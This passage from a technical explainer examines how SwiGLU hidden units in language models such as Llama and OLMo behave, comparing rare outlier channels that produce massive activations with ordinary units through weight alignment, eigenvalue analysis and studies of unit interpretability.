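The function sech approaches zero for large inputs of either sign, so a very large gate reading closes the gate. The constant $c_0$, about 0.6 to 0.7, matches the gate's typical size to that of Swish at the start of training. When $c_0$ is 0.7, the gate peaks at 0.35, and the value of a unit with identical gate and value rows cannot exceed about 0.4.

Averaged over three training runs at each size, the loss was 0.11 percent lower than SwiGLU's with 9 million parameters and 0.12 percent higher with 30 million. But these were very small models trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens, and the paper doesn't report their largest hidden values. If the SwiGLU versions had no severe outliers, the comparison can't show that models do equally well without them.

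In the trained 30-million-parameter SwiGLU model, about 5 percent of gate readings were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55 percent of the summed squares of the hidden values. Capping the gate at 0.88 raised perplexity by about 13 percent, and closing it completely above 0.88 multiplied perplexity by 2.6. Both changes affect many ordinary units as well as any outliers, so they don't measure the importance of outlier channels alone.

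### What equal performance says about individual units

The GELU, gated-attention and normalization experiments show that a model can predict text well without massive activations. PowLU provides some evidence that a model can also work without the most extreme hidden values. But a trained model may still depend on a feature that training could have avoided. For example, setting a single super weight to zero ruined Llama-7B, even though models with other architectures work without that weight.

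Hidden units may also have a privileged basis even if the model performs equally well without outliers. PowLU and MemGLU multiply a gate by a value in each unit, so rotating the hidden layer still changes what it can compute. Their units could specialize without becoming extreme, since a unit that detects a particular phrase might work as well with an activation of 5 as with one of 5,000.

These results also don't show that SwiGLU's outliers are accidents of training with no function. A model without them could perform the same function with several moderate units, or it could no longer need that function because a gate can turn off attention's output. To distinguish these possibilities, one could remove the units that contribute most to the first token in matched SwiGLU, PowLU and gated-attention models, then compare the effects on attention and predictions.

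## What do a few outlier channels tell us about the other hidden units?

LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 hidden units, or 131,072 in total. Mao and colleagues attribute its massive activation to one of them, unit 1417. They examined only one layer per model and did not try to count every outlier channel, but even ten in every layer would make up only 0.12 percent of the model's hidden units. Findings about outlier channels apply to the other units only if those units work in similar ways.

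### Why the findings might generalize

Outlier channels follow the same rules as other hidden units. Every unit multiplies a gate reading by a value reading, Adam calculates every weight's step with the same formula, and weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction. Fishman and colleagues' alignment theorem doesn't require extreme values either, only that the weights have converged and that the gate is wide open or firmly closed on every token. If most units met these conditions, and the conditions were sufficient, most would have aligned gate and value rows, and outlier channels would be the ones with the longest rows.

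However, the same rules can affect units differently because their loss gradients differ. A unit that must be large on a single input direction has the shortest weights when its rows are aligned, but a unit that multiplies two features can keep perpendicular rows under the same penalty. The $k^{1/3}$ argument for using one unit instead of several also applies only to a single output pattern for a single input direction.

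### Outlier channels are not a random sample

Researchers find outlier channels by looking for extreme values, which favours units with aligned rows even if alignment is rare. Suppose a layer has 8,000 units whose rows and down columns all have the same length. In 80 of them, the gate and value rows are identical, and in the other 7,920 they are perpendicular. The aligned units can reach twice the maximum value of the perpendicular ones, so they are the 80 units with the highest possible values. Someone who examined only those 80 might conclude that training aligns the rows of every unit, although the rows are perpendicular in 99 percent of them.

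The best-understood outlier channels also have an unusual function. They add nearly the same vector to the first token of every text, whatever that token is. A unit that helps predict a particular word has to respond in some contexts and have a small activation in others, so its weights may need to be quite different from those of the outlier channels.

Even the quadratic approximation that describes outlier channels may fail for other units, because it treats the gates as open and ordinary gate readings are often small. In the 30-million-parameter model from *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, only about 5 percent of gate readings exceeded 0.88. Swish removes almost a third of a reading of 0.88, and a larger share of smaller readings.

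### One large eigenvalue does not identify one unit

The quadratic approximation shows how alignment affects a unit. With an open gate, a unit with gate row $g$ and value row $v$ turns the normalized input $h$ into

$$(g^\top h)(v^\top h) = h^\top S h, \qquad S = \tfrac12\,(g v^\top + v g^\top).$$

The matrix $S$ has at most two nonzero eigenvalues,

$$\lambda_\pm = \frac{g^\top v \pm \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}{2}.$$

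To check this, let $\hat g$ and $\hat v$ be the rows rescaled to length 1, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between them. Multiplying out gives

$$S(\hat g \pm \hat v) = \tfrac12\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,(\cos\varphi \pm 1)\,(\hat g \pm \hat v),$$

so the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the rescaled rows. If $a$ and $b$ are the input's components along these two directions, the unit's value is $\lambda_+a^2 + \lambda_-b^2$. For rows of length 1, the eigenvalues are:

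| Cosine of gate and value rows | $\lambda_+$ | $\lambda_-$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| 0.48 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A unit with identical rows responds to one input direction, while one with perpendicular rows subtracts one squared component of the input from another, so its value can be positive or negative.

Sun and colleagues found a single dominant eigenvalue for each residual coordinate with a massive activation. It could come from one unit or from several, and if several units produce it, their gate and value rows need not be closely aligned. Suppose 100 units share a trigger direction, and each gate row and value row has a component of length 1 along that direction plus an unrelated component of the same length. The cosine between a unit's two rows is then only about 0.5. If all the down entries are 1 and there are 4,096 residual coordinates,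 the combined matrix has one eigenvalue near 100 and all the others are below 1 in size, because the shared components add up while the unrelated ones point in many different directions.

A dominant eigenvalue therefore identifies an important direction in the input, but not an important axis in the hidden layer. Mao and colleagues calculated the shares of individual units, which provide the evidence for a single axis.

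### Most units have nearly perpendicular rows

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) measured the weights of every hidden unit in 12 models, including Llama 2 7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they present as representative, the absolute cosine between gate and value rows was close to zero for most units.

The nearly perpendicular rows in Llama 2 7B are strong evidence against the idea that weight decay aligns the rows of every unit. The model trained on 2 trillion tokens, long enough for decay at common settings to erase almost all of the rows' initial values, so the gradients must have produced the nearly perpendicular rows. This may need no special explanation, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of coordinates are almost always close to perpendicular.

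Gerstner and Schütze suggest that perpendicular rows are also useful because they let a unit check for the same concept in two ways, which they call double checking. For example, the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. The unit's value is clearly positive only when both input coordinates are positive, which is true of a quarter of all directions. If both rows were $(1, 0)$, it would be clearly positive for half of all directions.

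But the unit with perpendicular rows also has a negative value on another quarter of the directions, where the gate is open and the value reading is negative, so it is active on just as many inputs. Double checking makes it more selective only if those negative values are harmless or useful. Perpendicular rows also need twice the squared length to produce the same value on an input halfway between them, so weight decay discourages double checking.

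Some ordinary units have partly aligned rows. Gerstner and Schütze report many outliers among the cosines in almost every layer. This is weak evidence of alignment, because a standard box plot would mark about 1.6 percent of the absolute cosines as outliers even if all the rows were random.

Their counts for OLMo-7B-0424, a later version of OLMo-7B, are more informative. In 159,879 of the model's 352,256 units, the down column had a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value with the gate row or the value row. Adding up their categories shows that 1,113 of those units, or 0.7 percent, also had a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value between the gate and value rows. They don't give this figure for the other units.

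Two random rows with 4,096 residual coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so training must have caused a cosine of 0.5. Partial alignment is much more common than known outlier channels, since Yu and colleagues found super weights in only four of OLMo-7B's hidden units. But it is still far from typical, and a cosine of 0.5 is much weaker than the near-perfect alignment in outlier channels.

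### How ordinary units respond to text

Weights alone don't show how a unit behaves on real text, because real inputs don't point in random directions. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that examines the signs of a unit's gate and value readings. They ran OLMo-7B-0424 on about 20 million tokens. For every unit, they recorded how often each of the four sign combinations occurred and which 16 texts produced the strongest responses in each.

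Their main example is unit 9634 in the last layer, whose down column closely matches the model's output vector for "again". Its gate and value rows have a cosine of 0.72 in absolute value. In the sign convention used by the tool, both rows point away from "again", so one would expect the two readings usually to have the same sign. If inputs were random, this would happen on about 75 percent of tokens. In fact, they had opposite signs on at least 67.7 percent:

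| Gate reading | Value reading | Unit's value | Share of tokens | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Negative | 67.7% | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | Weakly positive | 17.3% | Where "again" could come next, often after "once" |
| Positive | Positive | Positive | 15.0% with the row below | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Positive | Weakly negative | 15.0% with the row above | No obvious pattern |

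Similar rows can give readings of opposite sign. The rows $(5, 2)$ and $(5, -2)$ also have a cosine of 0.72, but the input $(1, 5)$ gives readings of 15 and −5. Ordinary inputs to unit 9634 may likewise point mostly along directions where its two rows differ.

The unit is most clearly linked to "again" when its gate reading is negative. Swish then gives a small negative number, and multiplying it by a negative value reading gives a small positive value that promotes "again". A search for the unit's largest values would miss this effect, as would a quadratic formula that treats the gate as open. The unit therefore works very differently from one that produces a massive activation.

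We can't tell from one unit how common this behaviour is, but Gerstner and Schütze found a pattern across many units in the tool's data. The more closely a unit's value row matches its down column, the less often its gate is open. The correlation was strong, so a unit's weights are related to its activity outside the outlier channels too.

Their earlier study also describes six units in detail, including unit 9634. Each promotes or suppresses a recognizable word, such as "review", "well" or "there". One unit responded most strongly to "Oh" in a text that continued with "well". The largest value any of the six reached on the 20 million tokens was only 18.63. The scale of a hidden value is partly a convention, but these examples suggest that a unit can have a recognizable function without extreme values. They don't show that this is true of most units, because Gerstner and Schütze chose units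 in the last few layers that they expected to be easy to interpret.

### One unit can respond to several concepts

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested randomly chosen units. They projected each unit's weights onto the model's vocabulary, which gives every token a score. If a few tokens have much higher or lower scores than the rest, the scores have high kurtosis, and the weights may represent a specific concept.

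They first checked this idea on units that other researchers had linked to single concepts. The median kurtosis of these units was higher than the kurtosis of 90 percent of randomly chosen units from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and of 95 percent in OLMo-7B. Some units therefore clearly represent one concept, but they are not typical.

The ROTATE method looks for several concepts in one weight vector. It finds a nearby direction whose token scores have higher kurtosis, sets aside the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again. The experiments used 50 rounds for each gate row and down column of 100 random units from each of two layers in two models.

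To test the directions found in gate rows, they had a language model describe each direction and write texts that matched the description. A direction passed if these texts activated the unit significantly more than neutral texts did:

| Model | Layer | Directions that passed | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18 | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22 | 58% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 4 | 46% | 17% |
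| Gemma-2-2B-it | 18 | 47% | 24% |

Removing individual directions from the gate rows reduced the unit's response to matching texts and largely preserved its response to others. This is better evidence than the descriptions alone that one gate row can respond to several separate concepts.

The method can't show how many concepts a unit represents, because setting tokens aside forces each search to find something new. Two directions found for the same unit could also describe different parts of one broad concept. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that an ordinary hidden unit usually has just one meaning. They are also more representative than the six case studies because the units were chosen at random.

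Avrahamy and colleagues also found that vocabulary kurtosis rises sharply early in training. This could mean that training gives individual units more specific functions. But training also changes the vectors that represent tokens at the model's output, which could raise the kurtosis of any direction, including random ones.

### Are ordinary units different from random directions?

These comparisons between units don't show whether training treats the hidden axes differently from other directions in the layer. A direct test would leave out the outlier channels and repeat the measurements on random mixtures of the remaining units. Published tests of this kind are hard to find for SwiGLU layers, but existing results allow two rough comparisons.

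The first concerns how much of a hidden vector lies in its largest entries. In *Prox*, Liu and colleagues found that hidden values in Qwen3-8B roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They calculate that the largest 30 percent of values in such a distribution contain 87.9 percent of the squared length. A random rotation would make the values nearly Gaussian, which lowers this share:

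| Hidden layer | Approximate distribution | Kurtosis | Squared length in the largest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, after a random rotation | Gaussian | 3 | 78% |
| Trained, original axes | Laplace | 6 | 88% |
| Untrained, without Swish | Product of two Gaussians | 9 | 93% |

The ordinary hidden axes therefore concentrate activity better than random directions do. But the untrained layer concentrates it even more, so this comparison doesn't show that training adds to the effect. The comparison is also approximate, because the Laplace curve may not match the tails well and the scale of each unit affects the result.

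The second comparison uses the cosine between a unit's value row and its down column. A high cosine doesn't by itself distinguish the unit from a random mixture of units. If every unit in a layer had a cosine of 0.6, a random mixture would also have a cosine of about 0.6, because its value row and down column would combine the units' rows and columns in the same proportions.

The spread of the cosines is more informative. Suppose half the units in a layer have a cosine of 0.6 and half have −0.6. Random mixtures of these units would have cosines close to zero, but the individual units would form two separate groups. Gerstner and Schütze found a similar pattern in the middle layers of OLMo-7B-0424, where a large group of units had positive cosines and another group had negative ones.

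Random initial weights would have cosines near zero, so training must have created these groups. They contain thousands of units and are probably the best evidence that training puts structure on ordinary hidden axes as well as on outlier channels. This conclusion relies on an estimate of how random mixtures would behave. The estimate would be easy to check, because Gerstner and Schütze calculated the cosines of every unit in less than a minute per model, and the same calculation would work for random mixtures.
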